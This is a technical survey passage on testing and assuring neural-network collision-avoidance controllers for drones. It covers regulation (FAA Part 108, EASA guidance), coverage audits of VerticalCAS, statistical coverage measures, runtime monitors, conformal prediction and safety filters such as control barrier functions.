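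Airline pilots later flew the system for nine months in ordinary traffic across the United States. The trial led to changes in the traffic-alert logic and tracking software. A similar trial of TCAS, before it entered wide service, exposed problems with its surveillance of other aircraft.

Whenever TCAS or ACAS X tells a pilot to manoeuvre, it broadcasts the advisory and details of the other aircraft. Research organisations, operators and regulators collect these reports to monitor the systems in service. They used the reports to find places where TCAS alerts conflicted with normal traffic patterns, and the designers of ACAS X then removed many of the unwanted alerts. A drone operator could collect the same information and add the recorded encounters to the simulated test set.

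Detect-and-avoid trials with drones have so far been small. Sagetech's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes three flight-test events with a prototype of ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for aircraft including helicopters. The tests combined the prototype with one onboard and two ground-based radars, all of which supplied useful tracks. ACAS Xr chooses its advisories from an optimised table, so these flights do not show how well learned controllers avoid collisions.

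Learned policies have much shorter flight records. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* reports 589 metres of collision-free flight, which would take under ten minutes even at one metre per second, and that drone was avoiding obstacles, not aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks are a research prototype and have no service record.

Accident records from crewed aircraft can reveal hazards that an encounter model misses. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. TCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would respond to its advisories. An encounter model fitted only to aircraft paths would not have included this conflict.

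In the Washington accident, by contrast, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided even though TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues. They use the accident to argue for ACAS Xr, which would extend collision avoidance to helicopters. A system can meet its specification in every test and still fail to prevent a collision that the specification does not cover. TCAS is a set of hand-written rules, so neither accident involved learned avoidance logic or shows how often a neural network would fail.

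Accident rates also cannot isolate the effect of one safety measure. The mid-air collision rate for jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, although traffic grew eightfold. Air traffic control, radar, procedures and training all improved over the same period. Simulations can estimate the effect of TCAS separately. In them, it reduces the collision risk by a factor of about eight if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions.

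### The US rule for flights beyond line of sight

Drones will accumulate flight hours faster if operators no longer need individual permission to fly them out of sight. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that such flights require an FAA waiver or exemption. Applicants must show, among other things, how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

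The proposed Part 108 regulation would replace this case-by-case process with general rules for routine flights. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and must by law issue the final version by 7 December 2026. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July and was still not final.

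The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones under certain circumstances, with exceptions near airports and heliports, in some controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. In ASSURE's trials, pilots missed more than half of the drones they overtook, even though those drones were large. Pilots cannot yield to drones they do not see, so the drone's own detect-and-avoid system would still matter in these encounters.

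The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026. In February, GAO recommended that the agency set technical milestones and divide responsibilities between government and industry so that drones can detect and avoid other aircraft. The Department of Transportation agreed.

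## Measuring how much of the operating domain the tests reach

Tests drawn from realistic traffic contain few, and sometimes none, of the situations that are rare in that traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants evidence that the data used to test a learned component are both complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover every relevant combination of conditions in the operational design domain, and representative if they follow the distribution of conditions expected in operation. Both properties concern only the data, so a developer can establish them without knowing whether the controller passed any tests.

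### What EASA asks for

Three of the objectives in EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) deal with coverage.

EASA asks developers to verify their training, validation and test data (objective DM-07). To check completeness, it suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals, which cuts the input space into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. To check representativeness, it suggests statistical tests of how well the data fit a distribution. EASA also asks developers to confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (objective DM-08) and to evaluate the trained network's performance for all pairs of parameters in that domain (objective LM-16).

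None of these objectives specifies a number. DM-08 requires the "necessary" level of completeness, and developers decide how fine the boxes should be. EASA expects the assessment to require extensive expert judgement in most cases. It also acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in a camera image, so counting points in boxes would not be enough for a drone that steers by camera.

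To keep test evidence sound, the guidance requires that the test set share no data points with the training set. Developers may also need a new test set if they change the network because of poor results. EASA prefers test data from real operations but makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed model. The ACAS Xu networks appear to be surrogate models because they were trained to reproduce a table.

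### Guidance, proposals and binding rules

The concept paper is guidance that EASA may refer to in a certification project, but EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first set and not as definitive guidance.

EASA published the first draft regulation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Public comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses as of September.

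The proposal sets general standards. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation, but it had not appeared by September 2026. The AI Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024, with obligations that apply in phases (EASA, 2026), but the detailed aviation requirements were still proposals.

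Learned drone controllers are also a poor fit for EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal starts with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Zhang and colleagues trained their lidar policy with reinforcement learning, and EASA would class a drone that flies with little or no human intervention as advanced automation. EASA (2026) covers both reinforcement learning and advanced automation in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, released in June for comment until 12 August. This is draft guidance, a step further from a binding rule than the NPA.

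The US Federal Aviation Administration belonged to the group that helped develop the NPA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In 2024, a joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, a US-based standards body, was writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation. EASA planned to use the working group's results to specify ways developers can meet the objectives.

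### An audit of VerticalCAS

Dividing the domain into boxes requires choosing the variables and intervals and deciding which combinations matter. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for doing this ("ODD" stands for operational design domain). An earlier attempt was ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace about a network that predicts remaining service life. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA and Collins sorted the data by mission pattern and operating environment, then judged coverage by looking at the resulting distribution.

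The new procedure produces a percentage and a list of gaps. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied it to VerticalCAS, the research system whose neural networks advise an aircraft to climb or descend. They used 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier flight simulations. Each row records the state of an encounter at one moment.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
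|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The bins make 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. Merging all intruder rates into a single bin, and all previous advisories into a single bin, reduces this to 192,000.

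Stefani and colleagues then applied two physical constraints. One removes states in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 feet of each other in the remaining time. With a level intruder and an ownship that can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, the largest altitude difference that still matters τ seconds before closest approach is

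*h*ₘₐₓ(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

Ten seconds before closest approach, this limit is 633 feet. From about 26 seconds upwards, the full range of 1,500 feet matters.

The other constraint removes states in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the ownship is below the intruder and descending. Together the constraints leave 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million rows reach 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Without the constraints, the rows reach 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%.

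The original simulations had a different purpose, so the low figure is not a fault in them, but it does show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. If each row had been equally likely to fall in any of the 76,416 combinations, independently of the others, about 1.1 million rows would have had a 95% chance of reaching them all. But successive rows come from the same flights. The ownship usually began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before closest approach and settled at one of a few climb or descent rates, so many rows landed in the same bins.

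The list of missing combinations is probably the most useful result, because engineers can write a test for each one, run it, and repeat the audit until no gaps remain.

### Combinations that should have stayed in

Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This claim seems too strong for both simplified variables and one of the two constraints.

Stefani and colleagues put the intruder's vertical rate into a single bin because the intruder flew level in all their simulations. This is safe if the operational design domain contains only level-flying intruders, but their list of variables allows rates of up to 3,200 feet per minute in either direction. A climbing or descending intruder also changes which altitudes matter. Suppose the intruder is 1,000 feet above the ownship ten seconds before closest approach. The audit excludes this state because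 the ownship alone cannot close the gap. If the ownship climbs and the intruder descends, both at the maximum rate, they close 1,067 feet in ten seconds and meet at nearly the same altitude. Stefani and colleagues note that the altitude limit would have to use the sum of both rates if the intruder can manoeuvre.

The previous advisory is one of the network's inputs, so the same encounter can produce a different command depending on what the system advised a second earlier. This dependence matters most for reversals, which Julian and Kochenderfer had to limit before they could prove VerticalCAS safe with late pilot responses. An audit that merges the nine previous advisories because they describe the system's memory, rather than the positions and motion of the aircraft, could report full coverage even if no test contained a reversal.

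The data reach at most 6,455 × 9 = 58,095 of the original 55,296,000 combinations, or about 0.1%. Running a network once in every original combination would take about a minute at the speed Jia and Rinard reported for their rounded controller, so saving computing time is not a strong reason to merge the variables if the aim is only to check single decisions. Flying a simulated encounter through each combination would take far longer.

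Removing diverging encounters has a subtler problem. Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if they keep moving apart, which depends on the controller under test. Suppose the ownship is 300 feet below a level intruder and descending, with 30 seconds left. If the network wrongly orders a climb and the ownship averages 600 feet per minute upward over those 30 seconds, it reaches the intruder's altitude just as they meet. Bak and Tran's tail chase was a failure of this general kind.

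This constraint halves the number of vertical rates to be tested at each altitude, while the limit on altitude removes only about a fifth of the combinations of altitude and time. Together, the constraints removed 4,454 of the 6,455 combinations that the data had reached. Many of these probably came from after the avoidance manoeuvre had begun, when the aircraft were already separating.

The bin edges introduce a smaller error. Counting only bins whose centres meet the altitude limit gives exactly the published total of 76,416 combinations, but this rule excludes some bins that lie partly inside the limit. Keeping every bin that the limit crosses would add 1,088 combinations, or 1.4%.

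### Why full coverage would not rule out a collision

A combination counts as covered when a single row of data falls inside it, even if that flight ends in a collision. Covering all 76,416 combinations is therefore not enough to assure the controller. The tests also need to show good results, and even then they provide little evidence about the untested conditions within each combination.

Each bin covers 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of the ownship's vertical rate and one second of time. Over 30 seconds, a difference of 200 feet per minute becomes 100 feet. Two flights from opposite corners of the same bin can therefore differ by 130 feet in their final vertical separation, even if neither receives an advisory. One may clear the 100-foot limit while the other breaches it. If the network's advisory changes inside the bin, the final separations can differ by much more.

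Stefani and colleagues explain this limit with Jeffrey Voas's software-testing model. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first condition. In collision avoidance, a test might enter a bin but miss the corner where the network gives the wrong advisory. It might also trigger the wrong advisory without visible harm because the network corrects itself a second later.

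More tests per bin help, but the total becomes large. Suppose failures occupy 1% of a bin and the tester picks points inside it at random. The tester then needs 299 points for a 95% chance of hitting at least one failure. That makes 22.8 million tests for all 76,416 combinations and 16.5 billion for the original 55,296,000. Ruling out failures between the points would require a proved Lipschitz constant or an analysis of each whole bin.

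Each bin also describes a single moment, whereas a scenario is a whole encounter. Many different sequences of states can pass through the same bins, so tests can fill every bin while covering only a tiny share of those sequences. No single second before closest approach has more than 1,600 of the 76,416 combinations, so in the best case about 1,600 one-minute flights that recorded their state once a second could fill every bin. If those flights were independent random encounters and none failed, they would show only that the violation probability is below about 0.2%.

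### Comparing test data with expected traffic

A complete set of tests can still contain the wrong proportions of common and rare situations. In a companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured how far their data departed from a target distribution for each variable. They examined VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS.

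Developers first need a target distribution for the variables that describe the operating domain. The study recommends basing it on real-world data or, failing that, on data from representative simulations, then physically motivated assumptions, and finally expert judgement or existing standards. An encounter model would be a natural source. For this demonstration, the team assumed bell curves for relative altitude and the ownship's vertical rate, and uniform distributions for the other variables.

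The chi-squared test is one of the methods that EASA mentions for comparing data with a target. It divides a variable's range into bins and calculates

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

If this number is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the test rejects the claim that the data follow the target. But a fixed discrepancy adds more to the number as the data set grows.

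Suppose a variable has 100 equally likely bins, and half of them contain 1% too many points while the other half contain 1% too few. That match would be close enough for most purposes. With independent data, chance alone gives a χ² of about 99, and the usual test rejects the match above about 123. The 1% discrepancy adds 1 to χ² with 10,000 rows but 197 with 1.97 million, so the larger data set would almost certainly fail the test even though its proportions are the same.

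This happened in the study, where the test rejected every variable, including VerticalCAS's time to closest approach, which matched its uniform target almost exactly. A second cause may be that the test assumes independent rows, which these are not. According to Stefani and colleagues, ForMuLA also found that the test rejected some data that visibly matched the target and was less reliable for small data sets.

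The team therefore measured the size of the difference in two ways. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the target share of each bin and *Q* the observed share. The other is Cramér's V, which the study defines as √(χ²/*n*) for *n* rows, so that it does not grow with the size of the data set. The team rated a divergence below 0.15 or a V below 0.2 as at least good, and a divergence of 0.5 or a V of 0.4 as a failure. The team suggested these thresholds itself, and EASA has not prescribed any.

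| Variable | Share of bins reached | Divergence | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| VerticalCAS: ownship's vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| VerticalCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: distance | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
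| HorizontalCAS: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| HorizontalCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| HorizontalCAS: intruder's speed | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Relative altitude shows why counting filled bins is not enough. The data reach nearly nine-tenths of the altitude bins, but most rows lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the assumed bell curve spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. This mismatch may be due more to the assumed curve than to the data. The team acknowledges that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences and that recorded traffic would make a better target.

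The study lists 100 bins for relative altitude, but any share of 100 bins is a whole percentage, so the 89.65% figure must come from some other division or calculation.

The divergence is very sensitive to empty bins. It would be infinite if a bin expected to contain data had none, so the team assigns each empty bin a share of one in a million. Suppose seven of 100 equally likely bins are empty and the data are spread evenly over the rest. The divergence is then 0.58, which is a failure. With a share of one in 1,000, it would be 0.10, which the team would rate as good. Cramér's V doesn't require choosing a share for empty bins, and in this example it is 0.27, or moderate.

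The reported values of V, however, look too small. When two distributions are nearly the same, V² should be about twice the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0236 for HorizontalCAS's distance implies a V of about 0.22, ten times the reported value. The study's formula divides χ² only by the number of rows, but its discussion also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one). With 100 bins, this extra division would make V about ten times smaller. Undoing it raises V for relative altitude from 0.17 to about 1.7, and all four variables that failed on divergence would also fail on V. The two measures may therefore seem to disagree mostly because of this scaling.

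Under the study's full criterion, a variable passes only if every bin contains data and both measures are acceptable. Four of the eight variables pass on the reported figures. But the criterion treats each variable separately. The data reach about 90%, 64% and 100% of the bins for the three VerticalCAS variables, but the completeness audit found that the data reach only 3.36% of the combinations. The two studies use somewhat different ranges, but that cannot explain such a large gap. A data set could also have the right distributions of altitudes and climb rates, yet combine them in ways that rarely occur in traffic.

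The result also depends on how broadly the developers define the domain. In the HorizontalCAS data, the ownship always flies at 865 feet per second and the intruder's defined range is 845 to 868, so the excellent score for intruder speed covers a range of only 23 feet per second. All four collisions that Bak and Tran published in detail involved speeds outside these limits, though they were found in the ACAS Xu networks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a method that produced a more detailed domain definition than earlier ones for the same collision-avoidance task. A more detailed definition can lower the coverage of an unchanged data set, because it may contain combinations that the earlier definition did not separate.

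### What other coverage measures miss

Checking every combination of bins is only one way to measure completeness. The alternatives need fewer tests, but each allows some kinds of gap.

| Measure, applied to the original VerticalCAS domain | Fewest tests that could score 100% | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every bin of each variable | 100 | Most pairs of bins |
| Every pair of bins from two variables | At least 6,000 | Most combinations of three |
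| Every combination of three | At least 192,000 | Most combinations of four |
| Every combination of all five | 55,296,000 | Failures inside a bin |
| Convex hull of the four numerical variables | 16 | Everything except the corners |

Pairwise testing is the closest match to LM-16. It needs at least 6,000 tests because relative altitude and time to closest approach have 100 × 60 pairs of bins, and each test can cover only one of them. Well-chosen tests also cover many of the pairs that involve other variables. This works well when one or two variables are enough to cause a failure. In a vertical encounter, however, whether the aircraft collide depends on at least three: relative altitude, vertical rate and time to closest approach. A set of 6,000 tests can include each pair of altitude and time only once, with one of the 32 vertical rates. If the controller fails at one particular combination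 of all three, the set has about a one in 32 chance of including it.

The audit's data would fail even the pairwise requirement if the domain included the full range of intruder rates, because 6,231 of the 19,280 possible pairs of bins involve an intruder rate that never occurred. Diemert and colleagues found that combinatorial testing and expert judgement together could reduce a large input space for autonomous systems to a manageable set of tests. According to Stefani and colleagues, this method does not measure whether the tests occur in realistic proportions.

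The convex hull of a set of tests is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. Its share of the domain's volume measures how far the tests extend. In four dimensions, 16 tests at the domain's corners score 100%, even though there are no tests between them. Adding tests inside the hull does not raise the score. Hirschle and colleagues examined this measure for aviation and found that it also becomes hard to calculate with many variables.

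Another way to measure coverage is to draw a sphere around each test and count everything inside it as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius. With five variables scaled from 0 to 1, a sphere of radius 0.1 fills about 0.005% of the domain, and doubling the radius multiplies its volume by 32. If a tester adds up the volumes without removing overlaps, 20,000 tests with a radius of 0.1 give 105% coverage, even if they all lie in the same small area. A worst-case bound requires the smallest radius at which the spheres cover the whole domain, which is called the dispersion of the test set. A high coverage percentage at a smaller radius does not provide such a bound.

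Hirschle and colleagues proposed estimating the density of the tests instead. Kernel density estimation places a small, smooth hill at each test point and adds the hills together, so the total is low where tests are sparse. Stefani and colleagues describe it as easier to scale than hulls or spheres. But the result depends on the width chosen for the hills. Wide hills can fill in a gap between tests, while very narrow ones make nearly every untested point look like a gap. Low density also doesn't show whether the controller fails there.

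EASA mentions principal component analysis, which projects data with many variables onto the two or three directions in which the data vary most. Developers can then plot the result and look for empty areas. This can expose obvious gaps, but points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in a direction it leaves out. For example, if a set of forest flights varies mainly in speed and tree density, the plot might not show that none of the flights took place in low sun.

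Other measures are based on activity inside the network. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. It is appealing because it resembles checking that tests execute every line of a conventional program. But a line of code often performs a recognisable function, while a network's behaviour depends on many neurons acting together. A single test can activate many neurons, so a small set of tests might activate every neuron of an ACAS Xu network while producing almost none of its possible on-off patterns.

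Experiments have also cast doubt on neuron coverage as a target for choosing tests. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to increase neuron coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a more biased set of predicted outputs. A drone tester who followed this measure might therefore spend time on strange sensor readings that activate a rarely activated neuron, instead of on plausible encounters that end in a collision.

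Stefani and colleagues point out that a network may represent two very different situations almost identically, or two similar ones very differently. Filling every bin of the input space does not reveal this. They regard coverage of the network's internal representation as a complement to their method and leave it to future work.

### Rare combinations and realistic proportions compete for tests

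A complete test set includes some tests in every bin, while a representative one has most of its tests in common situations. The two coincide only when traffic is spread evenly across the bins.

Suppose 10,000 of the 76,416 combinations account for 99% of traffic, and the other 66,416 share the remaining 1% evenly. One test in every combination gives perfect completeness, but only 13% of the tests come from the 10,000 common combinations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from real traffic is about 2, four times the study's threshold for failure. A tester who draws encounters from real traffic instead needs about 94 million of them for a 95% chance of reaching every combination.

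Confusing the two kinds of test set can badly distort a failure rate. If the controller fails in 1% of the common combinations and nowhere else, the failure rate is 0.13% in the evenly spread tests but nearly 1% in traffic. If it fails only in 1% of the rare combinations, the rate is 0.87% in the tests but 0.01% in traffic. Weights like those in importance sampling would correct both estimates, provided the tester knows how common each combination is and the single test in each bin is typical of that bin.

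Stefani and colleagues propose checking representativeness first. Once the data have the right proportions, developers check completeness and add tests for the missing combinations, which changes the proportions again. The change may be small if developers add only one row for each of the 74,415 missing combinations to a data set of 1.97 million rows, because the added rows would make up 3.6% of the enlarged set. If developers want 299 points in every missing combination to look for small failure regions, the added rows would make up 92%.

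Keeping two test sets is therefore simpler. A random sample from expected traffic can support a limit on the violation probability, and a second set can cover the gaps in that sample and test unusual combinations for failures. Results from the second set should not be added to the first set's failure count unless they are weighted.

Another option is to relax completeness by leaving out very unlikely combinations. Stefani and colleagues would allow this only if the certification authority accepts it. The developers would have to add up the probabilities of all the combinations they leave out, because many rare combinations can together make up a noticeable share of traffic. In the example, each of the 66,416 rare combinations accounts for less than one encounter in six million. Leaving them all out would exempt one encounter in 100 from testing, which is far too many if the aim is to show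 a violation probability of one in a million.

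## Recognising unseen situations in flight and limiting the controller

A drone can still meet a combination of conditions in flight that the tests never reached. Engineers can reduce this danger in two ways. A monitor can detect when a situation is unlike the tested ones and hand control to a more cautious fallback. Or a safety filter can correct the network's command whenever it breaks a safety condition. Both reduce what tests of the network have to cover, but each adds parts that need their own evidence.

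### Scoring how unfamiliar a situation is

A monitor calculates a score from the sensor readings and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest tested situation, which applies the idea of a test grid in flight. With a proved Lipschitz constant, a scenario close enough to one that passed with a margin is also safe. But a scenario includes what the intruder does next, and the drone can measure only its present state, so it can't calculate how close the whole scenario is to a tested one.

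Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. Zhang and colleagues' lidar policy has 157 inputs. If each varied evenly and independently from 0 to 1, the straight-line distance between two random situations would average 5.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. A new situation would therefore be about equally far from all the tested ones, whether or not it was unusual. Real lidar readings are strongly related to one another, so engineers often compare situations in a compressed form, such as the activity of a network's last hidden layer. But if the network represents two very different situations almost identically, the monitor can't tell them apart, which is the same problem Stefani and colleagues raised about coverage.

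A density score is the probability density of a new input under a distribution fitted to the tested inputs, and a low score raises an alarm. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, setting a minimum density is the same as setting a maximum Mahalanobis distance, √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)), which compares each deviation with the usual variation in that direction. High density does not guarantee that a situation is familiar. With 157 independent Gaussian readings, the density is highest when every reading is exactly average, so a broken sensor that returned only averages would get the best possible score, even though practically no real scan looks like that.

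An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. They tend to agree on situations like those in the training data and often disagree elsewhere, so the monitor uses their disagreement as the score. But networks trained in the same forests may all fail to recognise a wire and output the same course straight into it, so the monitor raises no alarm. The networks may also split evenly between passing a tree on the left and on the right, which raises an alarm even though either would be safe.

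### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a way to choose the threshold. Suppose *n* calibration flights have scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, and the engineers will accept a false alarm in a fraction α of ordinary flights. They sort the scores and set the threshold *q* to the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For the next flight,

P(*sₙ*₊₁ ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 flights and α = 0.05, *k* is 95. The next flight's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The same argument gave the 1/(*N* + 1) limit for the sampled worst case, where the threshold is the most extreme result.

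The formula works for any score. If the score is the error in predicting an intruder's position, at least 95% of errors will be no larger than *q*, and a planner can keep the drone more than *q* from the predicted position.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 flights, there is a 5% chance that actual coverage is below 91%. The 95% is also an average over situations, so if a tenth of the flights are among trees, coverage could be 99% in the open and only 60% among the trees.

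The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. Scores from independent flights drawn from one distribution are exchangeable, but scores from successive moments of a single flight generally are not.

A drone that reacts to its surroundings can break exchangeability even if the flights are independent, because its reactions can change the distribution of flights. Suppose engineers record prediction errors while the drone flies straight, and find that 95% are within 10 metres. They then program the drone to turn whenever the predicted region, drawn using that 10-metre threshold, touches its route. The other pilot responds to the turn, which never happened during calibration, and the errors grow. Even if the intruder ignores the drone, turning changes the distance and angle from which the drone's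 camera sees it.

Engineers can avoid this by fixing the threshold and then flying the complete system on fresh scenarios, with one score per flight. This is an ordinary random test, with the same limits on the violation probability as before. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) mentions a planner by Stamouli and colleagues that combines conformal prediction with repeated replanning. Its guarantee is probabilistic and holds only at the planner's discrete time steps, and the planner has been demonstrated in open surroundings.

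### Detection and false alarms

A conformal threshold limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects anything. A random score would also meet a 5% false-alarm limit, and would detect about 5% of unfamiliar flights. Whether the false-alarm rate is measured per flight or per decision also matters. At ten decisions per second, a rate of 1% per decision means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

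As with planted faults and search programs, engineers can measure detection only in situations they have thought of, such as fog, wires and glass.

Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, give figures from which both rates can be calculated for a simulated quadrotor, although their network recognises danger instead of unfamiliarity. It takes the drone's motion relative to a spherical obstacle and returns a number that should be negative when the drone can't safely recover. They tested it on 288 starts in which the drone was already moving quickly towards an obstacle. Braking alone could prevent a collision in 103 of them but not in the other 185. They compared the network with a hand-designed formula that has an adjustable setting.

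| Method | Dangerous starts detected (of 185) | False alarms (of 103 recoverable starts) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned function | 185 (100%) | 55 (53%) |
| Hand-designed formula, setting 2 | 120 (65%) | 17 (17%) |
| Hand-designed formula, setting 4 | 51 (28%) | 3 (3%) |

The learned function identified every dangerous start but rejected more than half of the recoverable ones. The hand-designed formula rejected far fewer recoverable starts but missed many dangerous ones. The simulation supplied the obstacles' positions and the drone's motion, which made the task easier than recognising an unfamiliar camera image.

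### Switching to a backup controller

A backup controller, such as one that brakes and hovers, can take over while the drone can still recover safely. Before each command goes to the motors, a program calculates every state that the command could lead to within the assumed limits on wind and other disturbances. If the backup could keep the drone safe starting from any of those states, the program sends the network's command to the motors. Otherwise, the backup flies the drone. If the drone starts in a state from which the backup works, it will always be in such a state, whatever the network commands.

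*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) tested a switch of this kind on a small real quadrotor. The quadrotor flew through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls. The network was still being trained, so a program checked its commands, and a conventional controller took over whenever the program rejected one. With worst-case disturbance limits fixed in advance, the program accepted an average of 25.0% of the network's commands in the canyon. When it estimated the limits from recent flight data, it accepted 63.1%. Each figure comes from five flights.

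The estimated limits allow more commands but weaken the guarantee. They extend three standard deviations either side of the predicted average disturbance. Even if disturbances followed a bell curve and the prediction were perfect, 0.27% would fall outside these limits. At the drone's 50 control steps per second, that is about one every seven seconds along each axis. Most would probably do no harm, but each would break a condition of the proof. Hadjiloizou and colleagues note that the method also does not handle a person suddenly pushing the drone.

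The recovery check seems weaker than a proof requires. It tests whether the drone could return to its current state. The published formula requires this for at least one disturbance within the limits, whereas the paper's definition requires it for every disturbance. The strict version would reject every command, because no controller can guarantee reaching an exact point against an unknown disturbance, so the flights probably used the weaker version.

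### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows smaller corrections than a complete switch. The designer chooses a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then allows only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant and the equations of motion determine how d*h*/d*t* depends on the command. Well inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. At the boundary, where *h* = 0, it may not fall at all. The inequality implies *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), so a drone that starts in the safe set stays there. At each step, the filter usually picks the allowed command closest to the one the network proposed.

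Suppose *h* is the distance to a wall minus a 1-metre margin, and γ is 0.5 per second. The drone may approach at up to 5 metres per second when *h* is 10 metres, but at only 0.5 metres per second when *h* is 1 metre. This works if the drone can change its speed instantly.

If the command is an acceleration, the designer can instead use *B* = d*h*/d*t* + *kh* and require d*B*/d*t* ≥ −γ*B*. Keeping *B* at or above zero limits the approach speed to *kh*. With *k* = 3 per second, a drone 3.3 metres from the boundary is allowed to approach it at 10 metres per second. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of at least 15 metres per second squared. A drone that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared would cross the boundary, even though its state counted as safe under the barrier function. The inequality therefore protects the drone only if a command within the drone's physical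 limits can satisfy it.

### Layers that allow only safe commands

Engineers can also make the correction the last layer of the network. *SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) does this for second-order cone constraints, which limit the length of a vector by an amount that may depend on the network's output. If an allowed output exists, the layer finds one for every input, even one far from the training data. It does so with a direct formula or by solving one equation in one unknown. Stopping the calculation early makes the correction less accurate but still gives an allowed output.

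They tested SOC-Net on a simulated aircraft that had to reach a goal behind a sphere. The aircraft's acceleration could differ from the command by up to 20%, plus an outside disturbance of up to 0.5 metres per second squared. For the barrier condition to hold despite any such error, the commanded acceleration *u* must satisfy

0.2 ‖*c*‖ ‖*u*‖ ≤ *c*·*u* + *d*,

where *c* points away from the obstacle and *d* depends on the aircraft's state and the limit on the outside disturbance. The left-hand side grows with the command because a stronger command can produce a larger error.

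Oh and colleagues flew each policy from 100 starts under 102 disturbance cases. One case had no disturbance, 100 had random disturbances, and one pushed the aircraft towards the obstacle at every step. SOC-Net satisfied the constraint in every flight. A network trained with a penalty for violations broke the constraint in 16% of flights. ΠNet and LMI-Net, which correct the output through repeated approximation, broke the constraint in 68% and 23% of flights, but their violations were tiny and neither had a collision.

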